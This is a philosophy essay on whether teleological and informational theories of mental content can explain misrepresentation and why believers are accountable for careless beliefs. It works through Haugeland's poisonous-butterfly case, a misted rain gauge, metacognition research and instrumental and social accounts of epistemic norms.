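Antony's and Toribio's problems are both normative, but Antony's concerns what theorists ought to say about a state, whereas Toribio's concerns what believers ought to have done. A psychologist who attaches the wrong sentence to R is mistaken about the reader, while the adult who did not wipe the glass is mistaken about the weather. The psychologist would presumably use the same sentence for the child as for the adult. If Antony is right, causal theories are wrong about what both readers believe, but we still have no explanation of why only the adult should have checked.

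## Testing theories based on biological function

Dretske needed a fact about the lessons, other than what the teacher wanted, that made the gauge-reader's state about rain rather than mist. According to teleological theories, such facts lie in the history that gave a function to the state or to the mechanisms that produce and use it.

### How selection gives a mechanism a function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts that pumped well kept earlier animals alive long enough to reproduce, and their offspring inherited hearts of the same type. The noise didn't help them survive or reproduce. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalises this explanation. Roughly, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors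 survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

Many theorists hold that only fairly recent selection determines a trait's function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. Learning can also create functions. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* gives the example of a rat that has learnt to press a lever for food. The rat has this capacity because pressing the lever brought food in the past, so the capacity's function is to press the lever. Learnt functions matter for human beliefs because some beliefs depend on abilities, such as reading timetables, for which no specific mechanism has evolved.

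A mechanism can fail to perform its function because it is damaged or because the circumstances are wrong, but it is malfunctioning only if it is damaged. As an example of the second kind of failure, Toribio mentions a healthy heart that cannot pump enough blood under extreme pressure.

### One hundred yellow butterflies

John Haugeland imagined a species of insect-eating bird that lives where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and makes the birds avoid them.

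Suppose that a bird meets 100 yellow butterflies, of which 90 are poisonous. The bird gains 1 unit by eating a safe one and loses 20 by eating a poisonous one. If it ate all of them, it would gain 10 units and lose 1,800, for a total of -1,790. If it avoided all of them, its total would be 0. A bird that could tell them apart would get 10, but suppose that none can. Selection then favours avoidance, although 10 of the butterflies would have been good to eat.

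Let Y be the brain state that occurs when the bird sees a yellow butterfly and that makes it turn away. Philosophers disagree about what Y represents, and so about whether Y is false on those 10 occasions.

Ruth Millikan, who has developed her theory in books from 1984 to 2017, starts from the mechanism that *uses* the state, which here is whatever makes the bird turn away. On her theory, Y represents the condition that had to hold for turning away to help earlier birds in the way that explains why birds still do it. Turning away from a poisonous butterfly saved a bird 20 units, but turning away from a safe one lost it 1 unit, so the condition was that the butterfly was poisonous. Y therefore means that there is a poisonous butterfly here, and it is false on the 10 occasions when the butterfly is safe.

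A state can have this kind of content without being reliable. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, mentions her example of very cautious warning signals, which animals give even when there is no danger. In the butterfly example, if only 5 in 100 were poisonous, eating them all would bring a total of 95 - 100, or -5. Selection would therefore still favour avoidance, even though Y would be false 95 times out of 100.

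Neander starts instead from the detector that *produces* the state. According to Martinez's review of her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander holds that a perceptual state represents things of a certain kind if the system that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to things of that kind, because they are of that kind. The bird's detector responds to butterflies because they are yellow. It would respond to a yellow butterfly with no poison, but not to a poisonous orange one. So on Neander's theory, Y means that there is a yellow butterfly here, and it is true on all 100 occasions.

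Martinez objects that what a system responds to depends partly on how one describes it. One could say that the bird responds to poisonous butterflies *by* responding to their colour. Neander similarly allows that our visual systems respond to cows by responding to the light they reflect, and she takes the resulting state to be about the cow and not the light. She can justify treating poison differently because a cow's visible features affect the light that reaches the eye, whereas the poison presumably has no effect on the bird's eyes.

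Shea starts from behaviour that has become stable because of its past results, whether through natural selection or learning. One of the behaviour's effects is its function, and its success condition is the circumstance that explains how this effect helped. Shea's 2024 paper gives the example of a finch species with aggressive red-headed birds and passive black-headed ones. A red-head attacks whichever finch is guarding a good nest site. The attack works if the guard is a black-head, which gives way, but harms the attacker if the guard is another red-head, which fights back. In an idealised version of the case, a red-head has a state that registers another finch. Shea takes this state to represent that a *passive* finch is present, because only attacks on passive birds contributed to survival. By the same reasoning, Y represents a poisonous butterfly and is false on the 10 occasions.

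Shea was replying to Christie, Brusse and colleagues, who had objected that a trait's successes are only part of the explanation of why it evolved. Selection favoured avoiding yellow butterflies because of the overall result, including the 10 lost meals. One might therefore take Y to mean that the butterfly is of a kind not worth the risk, which is true of all 100. Shea answers that a theory of content can deliberately use only part of the evolutionary story, because it needs to explain why behaviour succeeds when it does. This is a good reason to prefer "poisonous", which explains why turning away helped on 90 occasions and not on the other 10. "Not worth the risk" can't explain that difference, because it applies equally to all 100.

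The disagreement is an example of a wider problem. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories based on an animal's history face a persistent tension between giving its states definite contents and allowing them to be false.

| What fixes the content of Y | What Y represents | The 10 safe butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| What the state's user needs | A poisonous butterfly | Y is false |
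| What the detector responds to | A yellow butterfly | Y is true |
| What explains stable success | A poisonous butterfly | Y is false |

The theories may not conflict as much as the table suggests. Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, not for beliefs. The bird could have an early visual state that represents yellow and a later one, closer to a belief, that represents poison.

### Haugeland's argument

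Haugeland thought that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the bird mistook a safe yellow butterfly for a poisonous one, or that a bird that eats a rare poisonous orange butterfly mistook it for a safe one. If the bird is in good working order, its response can mean only "whatever actually elicits it in normal birds in normal conditions", and normal birds avoid yellow butterflies. He concluded that there is no biological basis for regarding a system as "functioning properly, but nevertheless misinforming", which would mean that biology cannot separate misrepresentation from malfunction.

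This argument assumes that a response means what normally elicits it. Neander's theory comes close to this assumption and gives the same result for the 10 safe butterflies. But Millikan and Shea reject the assumption, since they derive content from the conditions in which the response was useful. The example does not show that they are wrong.

Haugeland's conclusion is too strong even for Neander's theory. If a white butterfly looks yellow in the evening light, a detector that is working properly would produce Y, and Y would be false because nothing yellow is there. This differs from Haugeland's own case, in which he specified good light, but the system still misrepresents while working properly.

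Haugeland also rejected the view that social practices determine what is correct. If whatever the community endorses is correct, nobody who does what it endorses can be in error. Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes two requirements that Haugeland thought this view left out. When people tell what something is, they must be able to do so properly and "still get their objects wrong". The objects must also be able to "resist", by showing that a proper performance was mistaken or that the skills behind it need repair. For instance, a passenger may read the departure board correctly and then see the train leave early. She learns that she was wrong about the train and that reading this board is not a good enough way to find out when it leaves.

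On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the bird satisfies the first of these requirements but not the second. It can do everything properly and still be wrong about a butterfly, but if it flies away from a safe one, nothing will ever reveal its mistake.

Natural selection can change a species' habits, but it does not respond to errors as such. Suppose a bird gains 1 unit from eating a harmless yellow butterfly and loses 20 from eating a poisonous one. If 5 in 100 are poisonous, eating them all brings a net loss of 5, so selection preserves the habit of avoiding them, even though it is wrong 95 times out of 100. If 4 in 100 are poisonous, eating them all brings a net gain of 16 (96 - 80), and selection starts to favour birds that eat them. The error rate of avoidance has hardly changed, but the benefit the birds miss by avoiding the butterflies now outweighs the harm they escape.

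Haugeland's second requirement is demanding, but it differs from accountability. A dog that sees the squirrel on the lawn can discover that its belief was false, and it might even learn to watch the tree more closely. This would be a repair of sorts, but it would not make the dog accountable.

### Toribio's reply

Toribio agrees with Haugeland that a theory of content must separate misrepresentation from malfunction, but she thinks teleological theories can do so. In her view, a bird species has come to use yellow as a sign that a butterfly is poisonous, although not by appreciating reasons. When a yellow butterfly is safe, the bird gets it wrong because its environment is misleading, even though all the bird's mechanisms work. Toribio calls this mindless misrepresentation and compares it with miscounting the steps outside the front door.

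She says that we know something has gone wrong because the bird's behaviour has not helped it. A bird that avoids a safe butterfly may starve, and one that eats a poisonous orange butterfly may die. But a well-fed bird may lose nothing by missing a meal, and no available policy would have done better over the 100 butterflies. Millikan's theory provides a stronger reply that she could have given. The bird is mistaken because Y represents the butterfly as poisonous and it is not, whether or not the mistake does any harm.

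The stronger reply weakens Toribio's case elsewhere, because it answers her objection in *Normativity* that these theories reduce right and wrong representation to practical success. On Millikan's theory, *past* success determines what Y represents. Y can then be false even when nothing goes wrong in practice, just as Joe's belief about St. Louis can.

The rest of Toribio's reply is more damaging to these theories. She holds that they cannot explain culpable misrepresentation, which is error that a believer could reasonably have been expected to avoid. We can test this claim by considering people whose states have the same function.

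Suppose that two keepers at different aviaries sort butterflies for their birds to eat. Each has learnt to throw out the yellow ones, because birds that ate them fell ill, but 10 in every 100 yellow butterflies are safe. The first keeper knows that a guide on the shelf explains how to recognise the safe ones, but has never opened it. No such guide exists for the butterflies at the second keeper's aviary. It is fair to criticise the first keeper for wasting good food, but not the second.

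Both keepers learnt from the same kind of success, so Millikan's and Shea's approaches give the keepers' states the same content. Both keepers make the same 10 errors, and neither is malfunctioning. If we describe what they detect as Neander would, both are right whenever the butterfly is yellow. None of these approaches explains why only one keeper is at fault.

A teleological theorist could point out that the keepers also differ in that only the first believes there is a useful guide on the shelf. The theorist can try to explain the content of that belief by its history. But one can say what the belief represents, and how beliefs like it have helped people, without saying that the keeper *ought* to have acted on it.

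The reliance on history raises a further difficulty. In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) discusses whether these theories mistakenly use evolution to explain how something works now, and holds that they must also analyse the present properties that make a system able to represent anything. Accountability is similar, in that criticism of the first keeper depends less on how the keeper came to throw out yellow butterflies than on what the keeper can do about it today.

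### Whether a function is a norm

A heart is supposed to pump blood, but nobody blames it when it fails to. Either "supposed to" does not express a norm here, or it expresses one that can be broken without anyone being to blame.

Most teleological theorists prefer the first explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares talk of functional norms with talk of statistical norms, which describe what is usual without prescribing anything. Papineau, who defends a teleological theory, denies that beliefs are subject to any special kind of norm.

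One of Shea's examples shows that a signal can be incorrect even when there is nothing we would criticise. Some of a plant's seeds germinate in their first spring and others in their second. Wet years and droughts come at random, so a plant that produces both kinds of seed does better in the long run than one that produces only one kind. Suppose a chemical signal makes the first kind germinate. The signal's success condition is that it will rain that year. In a drought the signal is incorrect, but no seed had any information about the weather, and it would be absurd to say that this one should have waited.

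Jarvis defends the second explanation in *Norms of Intentionality*, arguing that functional norms are genuine but apply to states, not to the agents who have them. The argument starts with an example in which one man draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and makes some mistakes, while a city planner draws a plan for changing the city, and the two drawings happen to be identical. Where they differ from the actual city, the map is wrong but the plan is not, because the drawings have different purposes. The map is supposed to match the city, while the city is supposed to be made to match the plan. Jarvis suggests that beliefs represent things much as maps do, and desires much as plans do.

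On this view, having a purpose means being subject to a norm. Neither a plastic spoon nor a broken mousetrap will catch a mouse, but only the mousetrap is failing to do what it ought to. This "ought" does not imply that catching mice is good, since someone who thinks mousetraps are an abomination can still see that this one is broken.

If the norms apply to states, believers do not have to follow them. This answers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss's objection that norms cannot give thoughts their content by guiding the thinker, because people would need thoughts with content before they could follow any norm. A map should match the city, for example, but it does not follow that norm. "Ought" is often said to imply "can", but this does not matter here, since neither maps nor beliefs can do anything on purpose.

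A critic can reply that, in the bird's case, "supposed to" only describes history. "Y is supposed to occur when a butterfly is poisonous" would then mean roughly that birds still have Y because turning away helped their ancestors when butterflies were poisonous. Jarvis's test for fake norms seems to favour the critic. A norm is fake if one can say the same thing without the "ought". "If you want to annoy the neighbours, you ought to play loud music" is fake because it just means that loud music is an effective way to annoy the neighbours. If "supposed to" likewise means no more than the claim about birds' ancestors, the functional norm is fake too.

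Jarvis thinks that such a paraphrase would leave something out. Someone who judges that a chair ought not to collapse embraces a standard for it, but one can judge that a fork would make a poor chair without embracing that standard for the fork. This is plausible for chairs, which people make for a purpose and evaluate accordingly. It is less clear that anyone who accepts Millikan's account of Y has embraced a standard for the bird.

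Jarvis also doubts that a history of this kind is enough to create a purpose. A fall in the stock market may frighten people into spending and investing less, which keeps the market low. The market's low level then helps to explain why it stays low, but staying low is not its purpose. Jarvis suggests that purposes may arise when something persists because it promotes a real or perceived good. For example, Sally, who sincerely believes that she loves her family, misses one holiday visit because of work. This makes her happier, and she gradually makes a habit of staying away. Avoiding her family may have been the purpose of working through the holidays even the first time, though that happened by chance.

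This proposal is a problem for anyone who wants to use Jarvis's norms in a naturalistic theory. If a function depends only on history, it satisfies Shea's requirement that the explanation of content be non-normative, but it supplies no "ought". If a function also requires that something be good, it may supply an "ought", but the theory then needs a naturalistic account of goodness. Appealing to what an agent *perceives* as good does not help, because perceiving something as good is already a mental state with content.

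Even if Jarvis is right, these norms do not explain accountability. Like a norm of truth, they do not distinguish careless believers from careful ones. Jarvis separates the correctness of a map from the conduct of the person who drew it. Someone might have a good reason to draw an inaccurate map, such as to lose a bet to a friend without hurting the friend's pride. Criticism of a believer similarly depends on norms for forming beliefs, which Jarvis distinguishes from the norms that make a state a belief with a certain content. *From Negentropy to Norms*, a 2026 article on agency, likewise notes that getting from functional norms to moral ones typically requires further substantive assumptions.

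Jarvis does say that functional norms let us hold something responsible. When a drinks machine fails to deliver a drink, we can blame the cog that is not doing its job. But this is responsibility for malfunction, and when the bird avoids a safe butterfly, no part of it has malfunctioned. In people, malfunction usually counts against responsibility, as in Toribio's example of the woman with dementia.

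## Adding reflection to a naturalistic theory

When a child and an adult both misread a rain gauge because the glass is misted, only the adult should have wiped it. A theory of content based only on R, the state both readers are in, and on R's causes or history treats the two readers alike. A naturalist can reply that the adult has a capacity to reflect that the child lacks, and that this capacity is as much a part of nature as eyesight. A theory that also explained reflection would then explain how the two readers differ.

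This is the best reply a naturalist has, and one can build it in four stages:

1. *Monitoring*: the reader's brain registers how reliable its own perception is at the moment.
2. *Control*: this monitoring affects what the reader believes.
3. *Representing beliefs as beliefs*: the reader can think that she believes it is raining, and that this belief may be false.
4. *Training*: other people's questions teach her when and how to check.

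None of these descriptions contains an "ought", so a naturalist can use them all without assuming what the theory is supposed to explain.

### Monitoring and control

Monitoring can be very simple. Shea, Boldt and colleagues give the example of brain cells whose average rate of firing represents the length of a line, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*. The variation in their rates shows how far the cells agree, and so carries information about how reliable the representation is. This information is only a correlation. Shea and colleagues count it as a *representation* of reliability only if the brain uses it for control, for example by giving less weight to the cells when they disagree.

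Mist blurs the edge of the water in a rain gauge, so we can suppose that the relevant cells' signals conflict more when the glass is misted. We can call the resulting state D, for doubt, and suppose that it occurs whenever R occurs and the glass is misted.

How much the reader gains from D depends on how misleading the mist is. On the 100 days described earlier, ignoring R when the glass was misted would have prevented all 7 false beliefs, but also 7 true ones. In another set of 100 days, again with 30 rainy ones and the same totals for R, the glass is misted on only 8 of the days with R, and one mistake happens with clear glass, when a lawn sprinkler fills the tube.

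| | Days with R | Rainy | Dry | Probability of rain given R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | 26 | 25 | 1 | 25/26, or 0.96 |
| Misted glass | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2/8, or 0.25 |
| All days with R | 34 | 27 | 7 | 27/34, or 0.79 |

A reader who withholds belief whenever D occurs has 1 false belief instead of 7, and loses only 2 true ones.

Having fewer false beliefs does not always leave her better off. Suppose she takes an umbrella only if she believes it is raining, carrying one needlessly causes her 1 unit of inconvenience, and getting soaked causes her 4. Withholding belief avoids 6 units on the dry days but adds 8 on the rainy ones. She would do better to wipe the glass, which would prevent the same six false beliefs and let her keep the two true ones.

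Control by monitoring need not be conscious. Shea and colleagues cite an experiment in which people slowed down after errors they did not know they had made, and they think most animals represent the reliability of their own mental processes in this undemanding way. This helps a naturalist explain critical pop-out, the trigger for reflection, because Toribio herself describes pop-out as automatic and wholly sub-personal.

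*Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* gives monitoring a larger role. Imagining something and believing it involve much the same brain processes, and nothing in the resulting representation shows which it is. According to the article, monitoring must therefore identify where the representation came from, and the result determines whether it guides action as a belief does. You can imagine at will that you are ten feet tall, but you won't duck under door frames, and no reward would make you believe it. If this is right, a naturalist can explain why people don't choose their beliefs and still hold that people's own minds control what they believe.

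### The driver and the cyclist

A person who decides to wipe the glass does much more than a brain that discounts blurred images. Lockie (2018), in *Free will and epistemology*, explains part of the difference by appealing to *executive control*, a set of abilities that psychologists often group under three headings. Working memory allows people to hold information in mind and work on it, cognitive flexibility allows them to switch between tasks or strategies, and inhibition allows them to resist distractions and habitual responses.

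In Lockie's example, an inexperienced driver about to pull away from the kerb goes through the drill she learnt for her driving test, "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", but has a nagging sense that it leaves something out. She looks over her shoulder to check her blind spot and sees a cyclist speeding past. Once she has looked, she cannot help believing that there is a cyclist. But she did control the earlier steps of keeping the drill in mind, working out what was missing and turning her head. Lockie argues that these steps are what people assess when they praise or blame a believer, and that the driver would have deserved credit for looking even if the road had been empty.

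The gauge-reader is in a similar position. When she glances at the tube, she cannot help being in R, but she can keep in mind that the glass may be misted. Lockie's example also suggests how someone can be at fault for a habitual glance. Many young drivers stop using the drill once they have passed the test, and the careless habit is then hard to break. An adult who no longer thinks about mist when she looks at the gauge may likewise be responsible for letting that habit form.

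Noticing a problem and being able to respond to it are separate abilities. Lockie describes the Wisconsin Card Sort Test, in which people learn to sort cards by one rule, such as colour, and then have to switch to another. Some patients with frontal lobe damage can say that the rule has changed but go on sorting by the old one. A gauge-reader with similar damage might say that the glass was misted and still rely on what she saw, and it would be unfair to blame her. Reflection therefore has to include control as well as the right thoughts.

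Lockie doubts that mechanisms can explain all of executive control. Staying on a task and switching to another are opposites, so something has to decide between them. If another mechanism decides, something must determine when to use that one, and the brain can't contain an endless series of supervising mechanisms. Lockie favours the view that control emerges from feedback among many parts of the brain, the body and its surroundings, with no single part in charge.

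But a naturalist can accept this view. Shea's definition of a naturalistic theory requires illuminating explanations, not a reduction of everything to simple mechanisms. Feedback is also neither a mental nor a normative notion. The view would be a problem for naturalism only if nobody could explain how feedback produces control. Lockie admits that the science has a long way to go, which is a reason for caution but not for thinking that no explanation exists.

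### Beliefs about beliefs

The driver is thinking about the road, and the reader who wipes the gauge may be thinking only about the glass. To assess her own belief, the reader must be able to represent it. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, argues that the ability to represent representations gives people a second way of believing things.

Sperber calls a belief *intuitive* if the mind stores it as a fact and uses it freely as a premise in reasoning. The believer need not be able to think about where it came from. Sperber argues that some beliefs must be like this. Suppose Mary could believe something only by attaching the label "I believe that" to it. She might merely imagine or doubt the labelled thought, so she would have to believe it too, which would require another label, and so on without end. This argument supports the order of the four stages because it implies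 that a creature can have beliefs before it has any thoughts about them.

A *reflective* belief is embedded in another belief that supports it. In Sperber's example, a railway employee tells you that the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11.45. You may store as a fact that this employee, who can be trusted on such matters, said so. You then believe reflectively that the train is at 11.45, because you hold that belief together with a reason to accept it. You may also store the time itself as a fact. Months later, you might remember the time but not who told you, and then you couldn't say how you knew it.

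Sperber needs only two things: a store of representations that the mind treats as facts, and the ability to represent representations. A naturalist who can explain both can explain how the gauge-reader withholds belief. She stores as a fact that it *looks* to her as if it is raining. She does not store as a fact that it is raining, because she also believes that the glass is misted and that mist makes an empty tube look full.

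Sperber's division between intuitive and reflective beliefs does not pick out the distinct kind of belief that Toribio's second premise requires. Sperber describes a boy, Bob, who believes on the authority of his Sunday School teacher that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, with only the vaguest idea of what this means. Bob's belief is reflective, but it would hardly be reasonable to expect him to defend it. The adult who glances at the misted gauge believes intuitively that it is raining, yet she should have checked.

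### Whether a state is about a belief or about the rain

A theory of content now has to explain what makes some states represent beliefs. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that purely informational theories cannot do this. A state that represents one of your beliefs normally correlates both with that belief and with whatever the belief is about, so a theory that uses only correlations may assign the state the wrong content.

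The gauge shows how this could happen. Suppose the adult sometimes has a further state, M, which we would naturally describe as the thought that she believes it is raining. She forms this thought cautiously, so M occurs only when R occurs and the glass is clear. That happens on 26 of the second 100 days.

Sebastián and Artiga focus on a theory they base on Usher's work. It holds that a state represents whatever makes that state most probable, as long as no other state makes the same thing more probable. Rain makes M more probable than R does, since M occurs on 25 of the 30 rainy days (83 percent) but on 26 of the 34 days with R (76 percent). M also makes rain more probable than R does (96 percent compared with 79 percent). So if R and rain are the only candidates, M represents rain. The thought "I believe that it is raining" is then about the weather, even though it never occurs without R.

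Sebastián and Artiga think the opposite confusion is also possible. To represent a red moving object, the brain first represents its motion, so the theory may imply that the later state represents the earlier one rather than the object. In a comment on the paper, Dan Ryder objects that the brain often represents motion without going on to represent a red moving object, because many moving things are not red. But he thinks a revised version of the argument works, because the later state correlates better with the *combination* of earlier states for colour and motion than with the object itself.

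Rosa Cao, another commentator, replies that Sebastián and Artiga beg the question. She asks why we should insist that a state represents one of a person's beliefs if it is more closely tied to something outside the person. This is a fair challenge in the case of M, because so far only our label marks it as a thought about a belief. The best answer is that the reader might use M to explain why she brought an umbrella on a day that turned out to be dry, and no thought about the weather could do that.

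That answer appeals to function, as Sebastián and Artiga also suggest a theorist might. A state would then represent a belief if its function is to indicate that belief. They warn that the problem may return, since the theorist must still explain why the function is to indicate the belief and not what the belief is about. Cao responds by using Shea's test of which correlation, with the belief or with what it is about, actually helps the system perform its task.

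D, the state of doubt, does well on this test. It rained on 25 percent of the days with D, compared with 30 percent of all days, so D on its own is almost useless as a sign of the weather. But R was false on 75 percent of the days with D, compared with 21 percent of all days with R. D helps the reader because it tends to occur when R is false. Shea has used similar reasoning about signals found in the brain. As *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains, one part of the brain estimates how much reward a behaviour will bring, and an error signal indicates that this estimate is inaccurate.

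Sebastián and Artiga also suspect that once a theory specifies functions precisely enough, it may no longer need information. Cao thinks this would be no loss, because a theory based on natural functions would be just as naturalistic. So the objection is serious for purely informational theories, but it doesn't prevent a teleological theorist from explaining how people represent their beliefs.

The teleological theorist still has more to explain, because a signal that an estimate is inaccurate is not yet the thought that one has a false *belief*. Someone who has the concept of belief can also apply it to other people. The reader might think that her daughter believes it is raining because she looked at the same misted glass, and that they have both made the same mistake. The theorist could say that the function of such thoughts is to explain and predict people's behavior, including one's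 own. This is only a sketch, but the objection does not show that it could not be completed.

### Learning from other people's questions

If brains can deal with uncertainty unconsciously, it is not obvious why people need to be able to say "I'm not sure." Shea and colleagues suggest that they need it to cooperate. A brain can learn to use its own signs of reliability, but it has no direct access to those in another person's brain. If two people are hunting a rabbit, it helps if one can tell the other that he has a good view of it. Shea and colleagues report that people make better joint judgments about what they see when they tell each other how confident they are.

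People can also teach one another what to do when they are unsure. Someone who runs out of animals to name in a memory test can learn from others to think of farm animals, then pets, and so on. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* connects explicit thinking about one's own mind with similar exchanges, in which people track whether they have understood each other and ask for clarification when they have not. It suggests that this ability probably spread through both genes and cultural learning.

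Toribio adopts Daniel Dennett's idea that people could have done otherwise if they can learn to do better next time. Such exchanges show how a naturalist can use this idea. Suppose the adult's son asks her, "Was the glass clear?" The next time she looks at the gauge, she remembers the question and wipes the glass.

A naturalist can also look at what the learner does next to distinguish mere conditioning from the learning through reasons that Toribio requires. Electric shocks might teach a reader to ignore the gauge whenever it is misted. A reader who understands *why* mist matters will trust the gauge again once she has wiped it, and will be wary of a misted thermometer even if nobody has mentioned thermometers. A small child might learn to wipe the glass when told to without being able to do either.

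People can understand a bad correction and apply it as intelligently as a good one. Someone who has come to believe that damp air makes rain gauges unreliable on Tuesdays, for example, might double-check every gauge she uses that day. A naturalist can say that a correction is good if it leads people to have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. This is workable, but the umbrella example shows that a policy can meet this standard and still leave the believer worse off.

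### Being able to check and having to check

With these additions, a naturalistic theory can describe how the adult differs from the child, even if their records are identical. If someone had asked the adult whether the glass was clear, she would have seen why it mattered and gone back to look, whereas the child would not have seen the point of the question. This improves on theories that mention only R and its causes or history. It explains most of what the defensible version of Toribio's first premise requires, namely the ability to take up a proper query, but it does not explain what makes a query proper.

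It also does not explain why the adult *ought* to have checked. Lockie is right that people hold believers responsible because believers can control their thinking, and this explains why it would be unfair to blame the patient who cannot stop sorting by the old rule. But someone can have this control, and so be eligible for blame, without having done anything wrong. Dennett's account has the same limitation. A passenger who misses a train because the station's departure board was wrong can learn to call the railway next time, although she was not at fault for trusting the board.

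Suppose two adults have the same capacity to reflect. Both glance at the misted gauge and wrongly conclude that it is raining. One has plenty of time and has promised to tell the neighbours whether to move a party indoors. The other is hurrying out of the house with an injured child. Both know how to check, and both would learn equally well from being asked about the mist, but only the first should have stopped to wipe the glass.

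A naturalist can add the promise and the injured child to the description of the case, but would still have to explain why the promise makes it wrong to leave the glass unwiped and why the child's injury makes it right. Facts about how the two adults monitor, control and revise their beliefs cannot explain this, because those facts are the same for both.

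## Explaining why people ought to answer for their beliefs

Both adults misread the misted gauge. The one who had made the neighbours a promise about their party should have wiped the glass, but the one with the injured child didn't have to. A naturalist who has explained how both of them think still has to explain why the first should have wiped it.

Toribio's weak conclusion is that theories confined to causal, informational and functional facts are incomplete. To refute it, a naturalist would have to derive the "should" from those same facts. The strong conclusion is that no naturalistic theory could ever explain culpable error. It is easier to refute, because the naturalist may then use any facts that are not themselves normative.

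### Means and ends

*Instrumental* norms tell people how to reach a goal, and have force only for those who have that goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with G. H. von Wright's example that people who want to make a hut habitable ought to heat it. W. V. Quine thought that norms for belief were of this kind, and called the study of them "the technology of truth-seeking". On this view, people who want to know whether it is raining should wipe the window.

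Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, objects that Quine does not explain why anyone should have truth as a goal. Some people may not want it, and people are too varied to all share any one goal. Kornblith therefore argues that epistemic norms depend on having goals, whatever those goals are. To choose between two toasters, for example, you have to work out what would happen if you bought each one and how much you would value the results. If your mind produced whatever beliefs made you happiest, you would believe what you most enjoyed believing about the toasters, without learning which one would make you happier. So everyone who wants anything has a reason to want a mind that reliably produces true beliefs. Kornblith admits that this does not make the norms categorical, meaning binding on people whatever they want, but doubts that anyone can make sense of a stronger kind of norm.

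Kornblith was arguing against Stephen Stich, who proposed judging ways of thinking by how well they promote whatever people value. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, points out that Stich can accept what Kornblith says about toasters. A person might seek the truth about toasters and oncoming cars but accept comfortable falsehoods about politics or their own popularity. Whether people could do this is an empirical question. If they could, Kornblith's argument would not show that they should prefer the truth about everything.

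The obvious test is someone who does not care about the truth. Thomas Kelly had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and no goal that a true belief about it would serve. Yet if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have a strong reason to believe it. Hannon and Woodard discuss a harder case in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. Alexei has good evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that believing it will make him cold towards her and end a marriage he values as highly as anything. He convinces himself that she is faithful. This may be the best way to get what he wants, but his belief still goes against his evidence.

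Kornblith could reply that Alexei has a reason to follow his evidence *in general*. McGrath answers with an example. Someone moving a car from the driveway to the quiet street outside has some reason to wear a seat belt, because wearing one is a good general policy, but the reason is so weak that slight discomfort would outweigh it. Evidence that rules out a belief is a very strong reason to give the belief up, and that strength cannot come from a general policy.

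In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz (2025) ran two studies asking people about characters with no interest in the truth. One was Nancy, whose reliable friend tells her that Delaware's official beverage is milk. Many participants (109 of 189 in the first study and 174 of 301 in the second) rejected part of the set-up, most often because they thought the character would prefer a true belief to a false one. Participants who accepted that the character had reliable information and did not care either way still tended to agree that the character ought to believe it, with average ratings of about 5.5 and 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The best predictor of this judgment was whether they thought the character *should* prefer to believe in line with the information. This is awkward for a naturalist who wants to explain norms by people's desires, because what someone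 should prefer is another norm.

Papineau grants that even the "ought" of means and ends needs explaining, although he at first assumed that it follows from what people want and what they must do to get it. Someone who wants to poison a guest needs to get poison, but it hardly follows that they ought to get it.

This account faces a further problem in explaining accountability. If the adult who made the promise wants the party to go well, failing to wipe the glass was foolish by her own standards. But the neighbours can complain whether or not she wants this. If she told them that she had never cared about their party, they would have more to complain about. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that warranted blame for beliefs challenges most views on which all norms for belief are instrumental.

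A naturalist could respond by separating norms of justification from norms of accountability. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* defends naturalistic norms for gathering and responding to evidence, but denies that these norms come from desires or that a justified belief has to be a responsible one. This may be right about justification, but it leaves accountability unexplained.

If Kornblith's account worked, it would come closer than its rivals to overturning even the weak conclusion. It requires only facts about what people want and how they could get it, and naturalistic theories of content already try to explain what desires are about. But at best it explains why believers can be foolish, which doesn't show that they owe anyone an answer.

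### The usefulness of holding people to account

Edward Craig took a more social approach in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). He imagined people who had no concept of knowledge but depended on one another for information. If there might be a tiger nearby, for example, it helps to ask Fred, who is up a tree and can see further. Craig thought that the concept of knowledge developed to meet the need to pick out good informants. Since people also recommend informants to strangers whose needs differ from their own, the concept came to mark someone as reliable for inquirers in general. Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as tree rings that reveal a tree's age.

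Craig was explaining the concept of knowledge, not blame, but Hannon and Woodard extend this kind of explanation to norms. People need true beliefs but cannot find out everything for themselves, so they rely on others, who may be lazy or prone to wishful thinking. If everyone follows the same rules for forming beliefs, people can trust that others have drawn the conclusions they would have drawn from the same evidence. So communities enforce the rules by criticising people who break them and, as in Buckley's account of accountability, by trusting them less.

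On this view, people cannot escape the norms by being indifferent to truth, because others can criticise them anyway. Hannon and Woodard say that the norms "are in force because they are enforced". But they deny that the norms always give people a reason to comply. They think that someone with no use for evidence ought to follow it but may have no reason to. To make this seem less strange, they borrow Bernard Williams's example of a man who is nasty to his wife and whom no argument would motivate to treat her better. We can condemn him without claiming that he has a reason to change.

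*Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?* (2023) argues that the older, individual version of the theory deals better with people who don't care about truth. But the social version explains accountability better, because it shows why one person's careless belief is a legitimate concern for others.

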